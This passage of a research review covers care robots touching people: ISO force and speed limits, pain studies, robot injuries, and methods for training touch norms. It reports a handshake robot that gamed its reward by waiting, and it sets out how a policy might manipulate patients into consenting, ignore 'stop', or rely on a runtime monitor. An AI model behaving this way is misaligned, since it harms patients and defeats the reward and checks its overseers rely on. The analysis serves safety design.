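Pain often began well below the standard's force limits. Using the same third quartile, Behrens and colleagues propose clamping limits of 60 to 80 N for the chest (the standard allows 140 N), 100 N for the forearm muscle (160 N), and 40 N for the jaw muscle (65 N). Their values for the hand, 120 to 160 N, are close to the standard's 140 N. The gaps can be wider for impacts. They propose 110 N for the chest, where the standard allows 280 N, and 100 N for the shoulder joint, where it allows 420 N.

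Their fitted curves suggest that clamping at the standard's limit would hurt about 95% of people at either the forearm muscle or the breastbone. The group tested was 70% men. The rod had a foam tip 3 cm across, so a broader surface might hurt fewer people. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the standard's limits. People reached the most pain they could bear at levels above those limits, and very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises.

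Setting the force limit for impacts at twice the limit for clamping looks reasonable on average. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in clamping before they feel pain. Behrens and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.8 for blunt contacts, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so a single multiplier allows too much force on some body parts.

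The pressure limits may also be too high. Behrens and colleagues pressed a copy of the Mainz rod against 11 people and found much lower thresholds at most points. For the abdomen, the value that covered 90% of people was 49 N/cm², compared with 335 N/cm² in the Mainz data. Even with such a small group, a sevenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

A limit that allows some pain could be defended if it prevents injury, but it is not certain that pain always comes before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early evidence that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that causes pain. However, in Behrens and Elkmann's pilot study, which used small groups of volunteers, magnetic resonance imaging showed injuries that doctors had missed by eye, and their slides list pain thresholds above injury thresholds.

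ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the newer results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. Work on a successor, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project listing from DIN, Germany's standards body.

### From force to speed

A force limit doesn't tell a programmer how fast an arm may move. The force of a collision also depends on how heavy the robot and the body part are, and on how easily the tissue compresses. The specification therefore treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents skin and muscle. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, give the formula for the highest permitted speed:

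*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The combined effective mass, *μ*, comes from the effective masses of the body part (*m*<sub>H</sub>) and the robot (*m*<sub>R</sub>):

1/*μ* = 1/*m*<sub>H</sub> + 1/*m*<sub>R</sub>

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit as follows:

1. The robot hits a body part at speed *v*. If the person is moving too, *v* is the speed of one relative to the other.
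2. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, their kinetic energy has by then fallen by ½*μv*².
3. The compressed tissue stores that energy. A spring pressed with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*.
4. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for *v* gives the formula.

Suppose a robot's moving parts weigh 18 kg and it is carrying a 1 kg tool. The specification counts half the moving parts plus the load, so the robot's effective mass is 10 kg. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The combined mass is 0.57 kg, and the highest speed at which the arm may hit a hand is:

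*v* = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.4 m/s

A chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, which makes the combined mass 8 kg:

*v* = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.6 m/s

The table extends the calculation to other parts of the body.

| Body region | Force limit | Combined mass | Stiffness | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 N | 1.67 kg | 40 N/mm | 1.24 m/s |
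| Back or shoulder | 420 N | 8 kg | 35 N/mm | 0.79 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 8 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 3.06 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.14 m/s |

A robot may hit a hand at twice the speed at which it may hit a chest, even though the chest is softer and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 280 N. A hand is light and swings away when hit, while a chest hardly moves, so chest tissue has to absorb much more of the robot's energy.

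The effective mass of a body part differs from its weight because the parts attached to it also affect how it recoils. Zanella and colleagues note that an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, since the upper arm and shoulder move with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't easily pull a leg out of the way.

Counting half the mass of the robot's moving parts is a rough rule, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and direction of motion. The rule often slows the robot more than necessary, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose controlling an arm so that it responds to contact as a lighter one would, which allows it to move faster within the limits. The extra speed could be very useful on a production line, but it matters little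 when a robot is washing a patient.

### An arm resting on a mattress

The calculation for the forearm assumes that the arm can recoil. A patient's arm lying on a bed can't move far when a robot's hand comes down on it, so the contact is closer to clamping. If the arm can't recoil at all, its effective mass is practically infinite, and *μ* becomes the robot's full 10 kg.

The highest speed falls from 1.24 to 0.51 m/s under the 320 N limit for brief impacts, and to 0.25 m/s under the 160 N limit for clamping. The specification has no formula for clamping, so it doesn't determine which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a research paper named after the specification, compares several reasonable readings of it. DGUV's test method allows a short peak up to the impact limit, followed by steady pressure up to the clamping limit.

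A soft mattress gives way a little, so the force limit for a patient in bed probably lies between those for a free arm and a trapped one. Using the lowest limit is still wise, because a bed rail doesn't give way and the robot may not detect what is under the blanket.

Clamping can also trap a person, which speed limits can't solve. DGUV requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. A factory worker can learn where the switch is, but a patient with one arm pinned may be unable to reach it.

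### The force of a chosen touch

A robot that deliberately touches someone can use far less force than these limits allow. Cody, the robotic nurse that wiped people's forearms, lowered its hand until a sensor in its wrist registered 2 N, then moved the hand slightly up or down to keep the force between 1 and 3 N. The force averaged 2.44 N, about a sixty-fifth of the clamping limit for a forearm. Cody's hand slid along the arm at about 4 cm per second, roughly a thirtieth of the speed at which a 10 kg arm may strike a forearm that is free to recoil.

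Cody stopped if the force exceeded 30 N, and an experimenter stood ready with a stop button. Its joints were soft enough that pushing its hand 5 cm away from the arm would have taken no more than about 3 N. The 30 N cut-off was less than a fifth of the standard's limit, but the curves from Behrens and colleagues suggest that it would still begin to hurt about 3% of people at the forearm muscle.

Other robots that touch people on purpose also use fairly small forces. Tsumaki and colleagues built a skin-care robot that pressed with 10 N and caused no pain. A robot for oral rehabilitation had a cut-off of 39.2 N.

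The limits are therefore a poor guide to how hard a robot should press on purpose. A robot could scrub a patient's forearm with 150 N and stay within the force limit, and within the pressure limit too if its hand were broad enough, but the patient would still find it awful. Designers should start with the force the task needs and use the standard as a safeguard in case of accidents.

The limits also don't show whether a touch is welcome. Several of Cody's participants remarked on how gentle its touch was, but some would have preferred no touch, and pressing half as hard would probably not have changed their minds. The volunteers in the pain experiments accepted much larger forces, but they had agreed to the tests, knew what was coming and could end each one with a switch or a word. A patient who has told a robot not to touch them can reasonably object to a force of 1 N.

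Force still matters after the patient has agreed to be touched. A wipe that is too light may tickle or leave the skin dirty, and pressure that suits one patient may be too much for another. Ideally, a robot would learn what pressure each patient finds comfortable.

### People and contacts the limits leave out

The limits are for healthy adults of working age. The specification's sources include a 1988 survey of the body measurements of male military aviators, a group very different from the patients on a geriatric ward.

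The clearest gap is in the limits for children, and a designer can be misled by adjusting the formula only for a child's lower mass. Suppose a child's hand has half the effective mass of an adult's. Changing only that number raises the permitted speed from 1.36 to 1.89 m/s, because a lighter hand recoils more easily. This follows from the spring model, but it ignores that a child's bones and skin may tolerate less force. The formula also needs a force limit and stiffness measured for children, and it would be hard to justify striking children with a pendulum to obtain them.

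An older person's frail skin can tear when something drags across it, even under light pressure. In their clamping tests, Behrens and colleagues measured only the force pressing straight into the body, so the results can't show how much rubbing is safe, and a robot that uses a washcloth needs that limit. ISO's draft standard for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery*, classifies sliding contact separately from impacts and sustained pressure.

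Pain is also an unreliable warning of injury for some people. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may not notice a robot pressing too hard, and someone who takes blood thinners may bruise long before it hurts. Behrens and colleagues excluded volunteers with health conditions that might cause complications or bias the results. That was right for the volunteers' safety, but it left out many of the people a care robot would touch.

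The clamping tests lasted seconds, while a robot might support a patient's leg for an hour. Pressure sores can develop under loads that cause no pain at first. An old and much-disputed medical rule of thumb puts the danger level at about 32 mm of mercury, or 0.4 N/cm², which is several hundred times lower than the pressure limits for the back. Duration probably matters more than any single pressure threshold, so a robot that holds people needs a limit on time as well as force.

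The factory limits don't suit a robot that carries people either. Supporting the full weight of a 70 kg patient takes almost 690 N, more than three times the clamping limit for the back and shoulders. Nurses and hoists do this safely by spreading the load over a wide area and several parts of the body. A robot that catches falling patients would often have to let go of them if it obeyed these limits.

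### Standards for robots outside factories

A manufacturer can't fill these gaps with ISO 10218, because the standard doesn't apply to care robots. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, household products, service robots that the public can reach, and lifting or transporting people. The standard also leaves out the hazards of robots on mobile platforms and of uses with hygiene requirements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, found that the 2025 edition lists its exclusions in much more detail than the 2011 edition. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply to care robots either, although ISO suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

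ISO 13482 is the closest standard for a companion or home-care robot. The 2014 edition covered personal care robots, and the revision extends to service robots in homes and businesses, but not to medical uses. A robot that washes hospital patients may therefore be covered or excluded, depending on whether regulators consider washing medical.

In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that it has been published or soon will be.

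ISO (2024) circulated an earlier draft for a vote. It had separate clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, mental stress, and decisions that robots make by themselves. The draft is a better starting point for care robots than a standard that treats every contact as an accident. But if a clause on physical contact covers only force, a robot could comply with it and still touch people who have refused.

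Robots that balance on legs need further rules, because stopping them can be dangerous. Cutting power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. If the center of mass of a 60 kg robot drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 410 joules. Chest tissue stores only about 1.6 joules at the standard's impact limit. Most of the fall's energy might go into the floor, but even 1% of it, about 4 joules, would exceed that limit.

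A walking robot can also exceed the limits. Under the half-mass rule, a 60 kg humanoid has an effective mass of 30 kg and must move no faster than 0.43 m/s, about a third of normal walking pace, to stay within the limit for bumping into someone's chest. The rule was meant for arms on fixed bases, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why Digit 5 stops or sits down when it detects people.

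ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It was at an early stage in 2025, and it won't cover robots in homes and hospitals. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that humanoids could leave their enclosures within 18 months and that the standards for this were far from ready. Sárosi also found that standards lag behind the technology, though researchers are working on controllers that cope with falls and hardware faults.

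### Injuries and allegations

Robots have injured and killed people, but the best-known cases involve simpler machines than humanoids. In 1979, a machine that moved parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping center knocked over a toddler and ran over the child's foot, causing minor injuries. In 2022, a seven-year-old boy in Moscow reached for the board before a chess-playing robot had finished its move, and the robot broke his finger and pinned it until adults pulled him free.

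None of these robots was trying to touch anyone, and two of the three victims were children. The broken finger is a clear case of clamping. The machine was fairly slow, but it injured the boy because he couldn't pull his hand away. These cases are too few to show how often robots hurt people, especially since minor injuries at home may never reach the news.

The most prominent claim about a humanoid is still an allegation. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says he was fired after telling executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*).

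The lawsuit refers to impact tests in which a robot called F.02 allegedly produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). It also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. Futurism quotes the complaint as saying the blow left a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Robotics & Automation News cites Futurism but gives three-quarters of an inch, which is probably a mistake.

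Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) without confirming the claim. The suit as reported describes a near miss rather than an injury.

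Even if the figures are right, they show how hard the robot can hit, not how hard it normally does. A humanoid strong enough to lift a heavy box or catch a patient will probably be strong enough to hurt someone when its control fails. Cody's soft joints offered some protection even against a software fault, but a robot that relies only on software to limit its force has no such protection.

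## How the rules could be trained into a robot

Engineers can program a force limit into a robot's controller as a number, but they can't specify what a willing patient looks like that way, because a raised forearm or a glance at the cloth means different things at different times. A robot that interprets these cues well will probably have learned to from data, so the rules for touching have to shape its training. Designers can reward a policy for good touches, train it to copy people, let each patient correct it, or start from a general model that has already learned some social norms from text and video.

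### Rewarding a robot for handshakes

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) trained a Pepper robot to judge when to offer people its hand. They put it in a cafeteria, a department reception and common rooms for about four hours a day over 14 days. At each step it could wait, look towards a person, wave or offer a handshake. To offer a handshake, it raised its right hand and held it there for a few seconds. If a touch sensor under its woolen glove detected contact, the robot gripped the hand and said, "Nice to meet you."

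The robot used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. It received a reward of 1 when it offered its hand and someone took it, −0.1 when nobody did, and 0 for its other three actions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) gives the same figures and lists the experiment among the pioneering ones in its field.

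A neural network looked at the last eight camera frames and estimated the total future reward *Q* for each action. After each day's session, training moved these estimates towards

*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*′

where *r* is the reward that followed the action and max *Q*′ is the network's best estimate for the next moment. Waving earned nothing directly, but it could still come out as the best action if it often drew people close enough for a handshake.

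The robot also had to act at random some of the time to find out what worked. The share of random actions was supposed to fall from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps, but unreliable internet connections limited the robot to 13,938, so it was still choosing at random more than half of the time when the 14 days ended. That was tolerable because the most intrusive thing it could do was raise a hand, but a robot that explored by taking hold of people would touch many of them for no reason.

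Three volunteers then judged the trained robot's choices in 560 new scenes and agreed with 90.7% of them. They saw each choice before judging it, which may have made them lenient. The paper reports a higher accuracy of 95.3% because it counts a separate yes-or-no judgment for each of the four actions, so a wrong choice still counts as correct for the two actions the robot rightly left out.

The robot did less well in a live test. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) ran it in a public place during lunch breaks. People took its hand in 48% of its offers, compared with 17% on a day when it chose actions at random. That is a real improvement, though each version was tested for only one day. The result also shows that volunteers can approve of an offer that the person in front of the robot doesn't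 want.

### The threshold hidden in a reward

The handshake rewards imply a confidence threshold for reaching out. If an offer succeeds with probability *p*, its average immediate reward is *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 0.1/1.1, or about 9% (1 in 11). Even the random offers earned about 0.09 each on average.

A 9% threshold was reasonable for this robot because it only held out its hand, so a handshake could fail without the robot touching anyone. In the example that Qureshi and colleagues give, the person was busy photographing the robot. Offering a hand is also a way of asking, and the threshold is close to the 10% at which asking became worthwhile in the earlier calculation. If a designer gave the same rewards to a robot that took hold of people's hands, it could make almost ten unwanted grabs for every welcome one and still gain reward overall.

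With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of *c* for failure, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Penalty for failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 96% |
| 249 | 99.6% |

Qureshi and colleagues trained versions of the robot with the first five penalties. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1, it was reluctant to. The volunteers agreed most often with the version trained with a penalty of 0.1.

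A designer who wanted a 96% threshold could set the penalty at 24, but the robot might then learn never to reach out. If 17% of its early, random attempts succeeded, the average attempt would lose almost 20 points. The robot could easily stop reaching out before it had learned to recognize the people who would welcome a touch. A better design would give it a separate action for asking, with a small penalty of its own, so that it could learn about people without touching them.

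Another problem was that the touch sensor couldn't distinguish a handshake from a poke. If a curious visitor had prodded the glove, the robot would have gripped their finger and scored a point. The robot also had no memory of whom it had greeted. If someone shook its hand and stayed where they were, it offered its hand again, and after a few seconds people stopped responding. A penalty of 0.1 did little to discourage these repeated offers.

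### When the reward measures the wrong thing

For the 2018 experiment, the team tried a reward that didn't depend on handshakes. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact and a smile would follow each action. The robot earned 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all were wrong and 0 otherwise. It learned from recordings of the original 14 days. In the live test, people took its hand 51% of the times it offered, about as often as with the direct reward.

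Qureshi and colleagues regard the three events as signs of a good interaction, but they rewarded the robot for predicting whether the events would happen. A confident prediction that nothing would happen could earn as much as a correctly predicted handshake. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong predictions, the robot "hacked the reward function" by mostly waiting, since people are easier to predict when left alone. This is a fairly harmless case of a common problem, in which a policy scores well in a way its designers didn't intend.

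Rewarding the robot directly for smiles would probably be worse. NAO's pats drew many smiles and laughs, but one student was terrified at first. A policy that earned a point for each smile would learn to pat people without warning, because surprise makes people laugh.

Designers might instead reward the robot when people tolerate a touch. In the Cody experiment, a reward based on whether people pulled away would have counted the second wipe as a success for every participant, including those who would have preferred no touch. This reward would be even more misleading for patients who depend on the robot.

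Rewarding the robot for getting permission is less safe than it looks. If the policy also controls how and when the robot asks, training will favor anything that raises the rate of agreement. The robot might learn to pat the patient's hand while asking, as NAO did when more students said yes, or to ask when patients are drowsy or no nurse is nearby. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the robot's log would still contain a "yes" for every touch.

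The robot would also get more patients to say "yes" by asking repeatedly. Suppose an unwilling patient has a one-in-20 chance of giving in each time the robot asks. If the chances are independent, asking ten times will produce a "yes" from about 40% of unwilling patients.

One remedy is to give the robot the same reward for respecting a "no" as for a touch the patient agreed to, with a small deduction for asking in both cases. The robot then gains nothing by changing the patient's answer. Another is to let the policy decide whether to ask, but not let it choose the wording, ask twice or touch the patient while waiting for an answer. Designers could also base rewards on private interviews, which would give them far less data but come closer to measuring what they want to know.

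### Copying when people touch

Engineers can avoid writing a reward by using imitation learning, in which they record what people do in various situations and train the robot's policy to do the same. The simplest version for touch copies only the timing of people's touches.

Zheng (2022), in *Modeling Robot Hand Touch Behaviors to Express Emotions*, began with the example of couples in a cinema, who may clutch each other the moment they are frightened but touch after a moving scene, once the feeling has built up. To find out what people would want from a robot, Zheng had 48 adults watch three horror clips and three heartwarming ones beside the android ERICA, with its left hand resting on their right hand. Participants marked the climax of each clip and chose when ERICA should tighten its grip and for how long. They could replay the clip and adjust the grip until they were satisfied.

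On average, people wanted the grip to start about 3.7 seconds before the climax of a horror clip and about 6.5 seconds after that of a heartwarming one. Zheng fitted a normal-inverse Gaussian distribution to these times, a bell-like curve that can lean to one side and allows for extreme values. The robot, ERICA, could then pick a time at random from the curve. Because the times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 7.8 seconds for horror clips and 10.9 for heartwarming ones, ERICA discarded any time more than one standard deviation from the average.

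The model was only partly successful when Shiomi, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested it on 16 new people in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Grip Behavior Model to Express Emotions*, using each curve with both kinds of video. Participants found the horror timing more natural for both, even though the heartwarming curve had accurately captured what the first group asked for. Neither curve made people feel more empathy from the robot or towards it.

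The most likely explanation is that the first group had watched each clip repeatedly and knew what was coming, while the second group was seeing it for the first time. A squeeze before the climax may seem sympathetic to someone who doesn't know how the scene will end. Shiomi and colleagues warn that copying human choices directly can miss better settings for a robot. The same could happen if nurses labeled recordings of bed baths after watching them to the end, because they would know what was coming and the patient being washed would not.

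A timing model also can't be used to decide whether a robot should touch someone at all. Zheng's participants gave a grip time for every clip, so the data has no example of a person the robot shouldn't have gripped. ERICA's hand was already on the participants' hands, so the model can only time a squeeze after contact has begun.

Strangers seldom touch each other, so the affectionate touch in larger collections of recordings is probably mostly between couples, relatives and friends, and the footage doesn't show how well they know each other. A robot trained on it could learn that a sad person usually gets an arm around the shoulders, and do the same to a visitor it met a minute ago. The body maps by Suvilehto's team suggest that most people wouldn't allow a stranger to do that. Engineers could label each recording with the relationship, or use only encounters that resemble the robot's own,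 such as a new nurse meeting a patient.

People who dislike touch are likely to be missing from the recordings. Their friends have learned not to hug them, they have little reason to volunteer for experiments on touch, and researchers may exclude those who do take part, as happened to one touch-avoidant student in the NAO experiment. A policy trained without them can't learn what their discomfort looks like, and testing it on volunteers similar to those in the recordings wouldn't reveal the problem. Designers would need to recruit touch-averse people and record them declining a touch, which can be done without touching them.

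### Learning one patient's preferences

A robot can also learn from the person it is touching. The most developed such system for washing is *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute. It is designed for tasks in which several parts of a robot's arm touch someone at once. For example, a robot that reaches across a patient to wipe an upper arm may rest on the stomach and the shoulder. If it eases off the stomach, it may press harder on the shoulder, so it has to learn which contact matters more to this patient.

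PrioriTouch treats this as a ranking problem. One objective is to keep the cloth on its path, and the others are to keep the force on each body part below a comfort limit. The controller carries them out in strict order, so a lower objective can use only the movements that don't disturb those above it.

An algorithm called LinUCB-Rank learns the order. It is a contextual bandit, a method that picks an option to suit the situation, sees how well that option did, and balances options that have worked against ones it knows little about. To fill each place in the ranking, it uses a score of the form

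θ·*z* + α√(*z*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*z*)

Here *z* describes the situation, including the force on each body part and the places in the ranking already filled. The first term is the predicted reward. The second term is larger when the robot has little experience of similar situations, and α sets the weight of the second term. After filling the first place, the algorithm chooses among the remaining objectives for the second, and so on. The reward rises when the ranking puts the body part the patient complained about in the right place, and falls when any force exceeds its limit.

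Trying out rankings on a patient could hurt, because moving one body part up the list can increase the force on another. PrioriTouch therefore experiments in a simulation:

1. The patient says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", and the robot lowers the limit for the abdomen slightly.
2. It moves its arm away to a safe position.
3. It copies the patient's posture and the points of contact into a simulated version of the scene.
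4. It tries different rankings there until the results settle.
5. It returns to the patient and continues with the new ranking.

The fourth step took about 52 seconds on average at first and about 30 seconds once the robot had more information about the person. Ten of the 11 people in a separate test preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving a force in newtons.

The robot's starting assumptions came from a survey of 98 people with an average age of 58, half of whom reported a disability. On a body map divided into 37 regions, each person marked where they would be comfortable being touched by a soft home robot. They chose arms and hands most often, favored the back for firmer support, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

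In simulated bed baths with three imaginary patients, PrioriTouch exceeded the comfort limits significantly less often than a fixed ranking or a simple rule that dealt with the largest excess force first. Another established method for whole-arm control exceeded them about three times as often as PrioriTouch. The team also ran a small trial in which a real robot wiped ground coffee off the arms and legs of eight people without visible mobility problems. The table shows the participants' average ratings out of 5.

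| Method | Task performance | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 2.53 | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| PrioriTouch | 3.06 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants preferred PrioriTouch. If neither method were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The safety and comfort ratings barely differ, perhaps because both methods scored near the maximum. So people may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it cleaned better.

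Madan and colleagues set the first comfort limits by multiplying the force at which a body part starts to hurt by 0.7, and then by how often people had chosen that part relative to the favorite. This method calls for some caution because it treats people's reluctance to be touched somewhere as a reason to touch them more gently there, rather than not at all. Suppose people chose a region a tenth as often as the favorite and it starts to hurt at 70 N. Its limit would be 4.9 N, about twice the force with which Cody wiped arms. The formula would let the robot touch people there gently even though most had said they didn't want it to. This does little harm if the robot only brushes against such places while doing a task the patient has agreed to, but it would be a serious mistake to use the formula to choose where to touch.

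PrioriTouch also learns from complaints, so a patient has to feel discomfort and report it before the system can adjust. The people in the trial had practiced giving feedback. The system couldn't distinguish a patient who can't speak, or who doesn't like to make a fuss, from one whose comfort limits are already set correctly. The system is best suited to refining how a robot washes someone who has agreed to be washed and can say when something is wrong.

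### General models and unstated norms

Many newer robots start from a model trained on huge amounts of text, images and video. Often one model does the reasoning and breaks a request into steps, while a vision-language-action model moves the arms. The training data covers far more social situations than any handshake robot could encounter, so these models might already be able to predict when a touch is welcome.

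In an early test, *EgoNormia* (2025) asked models about videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint and found that they understood physical social norms less well than humans. The models were generally good at vision and reasoning, but they misjudged which norms made sense in a scene and which should take priority.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, object that EgoNormia gives models a list of answers, which a robot at a bedside never gets. They had 12 models watch similar clips, propose actions themselves and support each with visible facts. The models often suggested plausible actions and noticed relevant details, but struggled to connect the actions to the right details. This matters for touch because if a patient carrying a cup flinches, and the model holds back because of the cup rather than the flinch, it will reach out once the cup is gone.

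NoRA also measured agreement between two annotators who worked independently on the same clips. Their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which to choose. A model that matched one annotator perfectly would still often disagree with another.

A model that has learned a social norm may still not follow it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes, such as reaching a place across a road. The models could reach each goal by following or breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. They achieved 67.4% of the goals but followed the norm in only 24.7% of trials. When the instructions stated the exact rule, the models followed it in 63.8% of trials. Compliance rose most for staying out of private rooms, from 0.7% to 71.3%.

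The researchers tried more kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the model received | Goals achieved | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| A hint from a small model trained to spot norms | 74.2% | 50.2% |
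| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

A plain description of the scene helped the model almost as much as the rule itself, while a list of general norms barely helped. Apparently, the model could behave appropriately but failed to identify which facts were relevant. This suggests that a care robot could benefit more from a prompt like "the patient is awake, has not answered and cannot move her left arm" than from a page of advice about respect.

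None of NormAct's 11 task types involves touching anyone, so these results are only indirect evidence about touch. The closest tasks are about waiting, interrupting and asking before using someone's things. The models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better.

Tests of newer models have mostly used simpler situations. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six models four unsafe physical instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, which implies that the other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. Refusing such an order is much easier than judging whether a tearful patient wants company.

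Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks also focus on danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, which uses realistic injury scenarios. Models were worse at spotting risks in images or video than in text, and smaller, faster models usually did worse than larger ones. Both are problems for a robot that has to notice a flinch and react within a second.

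A third version followed in July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a reasoning model will refuse to trigger an unsafe movement and will ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help when uncertain is close to what a robot needs to do before touching someone. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that DeepMind's latest reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it continue only once the area is clear. This rule is sensible in a warehouse, but it would prevent a robot from giving a bed bath. In the model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, and the first kind it lists is healthcare.

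### Rules in plain language

Because these models can process text, designers can also give them written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of such rules a constitution and cites Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as a precursor. The paper, which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, found that constitutions can improve models' safety judgments. It also describes ways to amend the rules automatically, for instance by checking whether a rule still gives the right answer in a hypothetical variation of a situation.

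For touch, a constitution might include "Ask before touching a person's face" and "Treat silence as no answer". Staff and patients can read and argue about such rules, which they can't do with a reward of −0.1. A hospital can also change a rule in minutes without retraining the model.

Amending rules automatically tends to make them more general, which could be a drawback. A broad rule such as "respect people's physical boundaries" covers more cases, but the model must still infer what a robot should do beside a patient who hasn't spoken. In NormAct, broad categories helped much less than exact rules. Care robots may need long lists of specific rules and a way to select the relevant one at the right moment.

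These models don't reliably follow even exact rules. The three models in NormAct still broke the norm in more than a third of trials after reading it. Some of these failures came from conflicts between the rule and the goal, which became more common as the instructions grew more explicit. A robot that has to wash a reluctant patient's arm faces this kind of conflict.

### Penalties inside the policy and limits outside it

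Designers can enforce a rule about touch during training by subtracting points whenever the policy breaks it. They can also enforce it while the robot is running by adding a runtime monitor, a separate program that blocks any action the rule forbids before it reaches the motors.

The advantage of penalties is that a policy can use everything the cameras show. It can learn to slow the robot's hand when a person's shoulder begins to stiffen, long before any simple rule would apply. A penalty also extends to situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, and it allows trade-offs. If a patient is falling, the robot can grip them uninvited despite the penalty, because a fall would be much worse.

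Penalties can fail when breaking a rule earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each stroke of the cloth and loses 10 if it ignores a patient who says "stop". If the patient speaks up with 15 strokes to go, stopping earns nothing more and carrying on earns a net 5. Designers can fix this by applying the penalty to every stroke after the refusal, but they have to notice the problem first. The penalty also applies only in training, and the policy may behave differently on a ward, especially with patients unlike those it learned from.

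A limit outside the policy applies regardless of what the policy has learned. If a patient tells staff that the robot must never touch her left arm, a nurse can add that rule and it will apply to the robot's next movement. Anyone can read the rule, and the reward for clean skin can't outweigh it.

A limit imposed from outside the trained policy can act only on what the robot can detect. No program can enforce the rule "never touch an unwilling patient", because no sensor measures willingness. The nearest enforceable version is "never touch a patient who hasn't said yes", but a robot trained with the wrong reward will satisfy that rule by talking patients into saying yes. Limits can also be too crude. A program that cuts off all contact at the word "stop" would make the robot drop a patient it was lifting out of a chair.

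A policy can also come to depend on the blocking program. If the program is on during training and blocked attempts carry no penalty, training does not discourage those attempts. The robot may then reach for unwilling patients hundreds of times a day, and the first time the program fails, it will be able to touch one.

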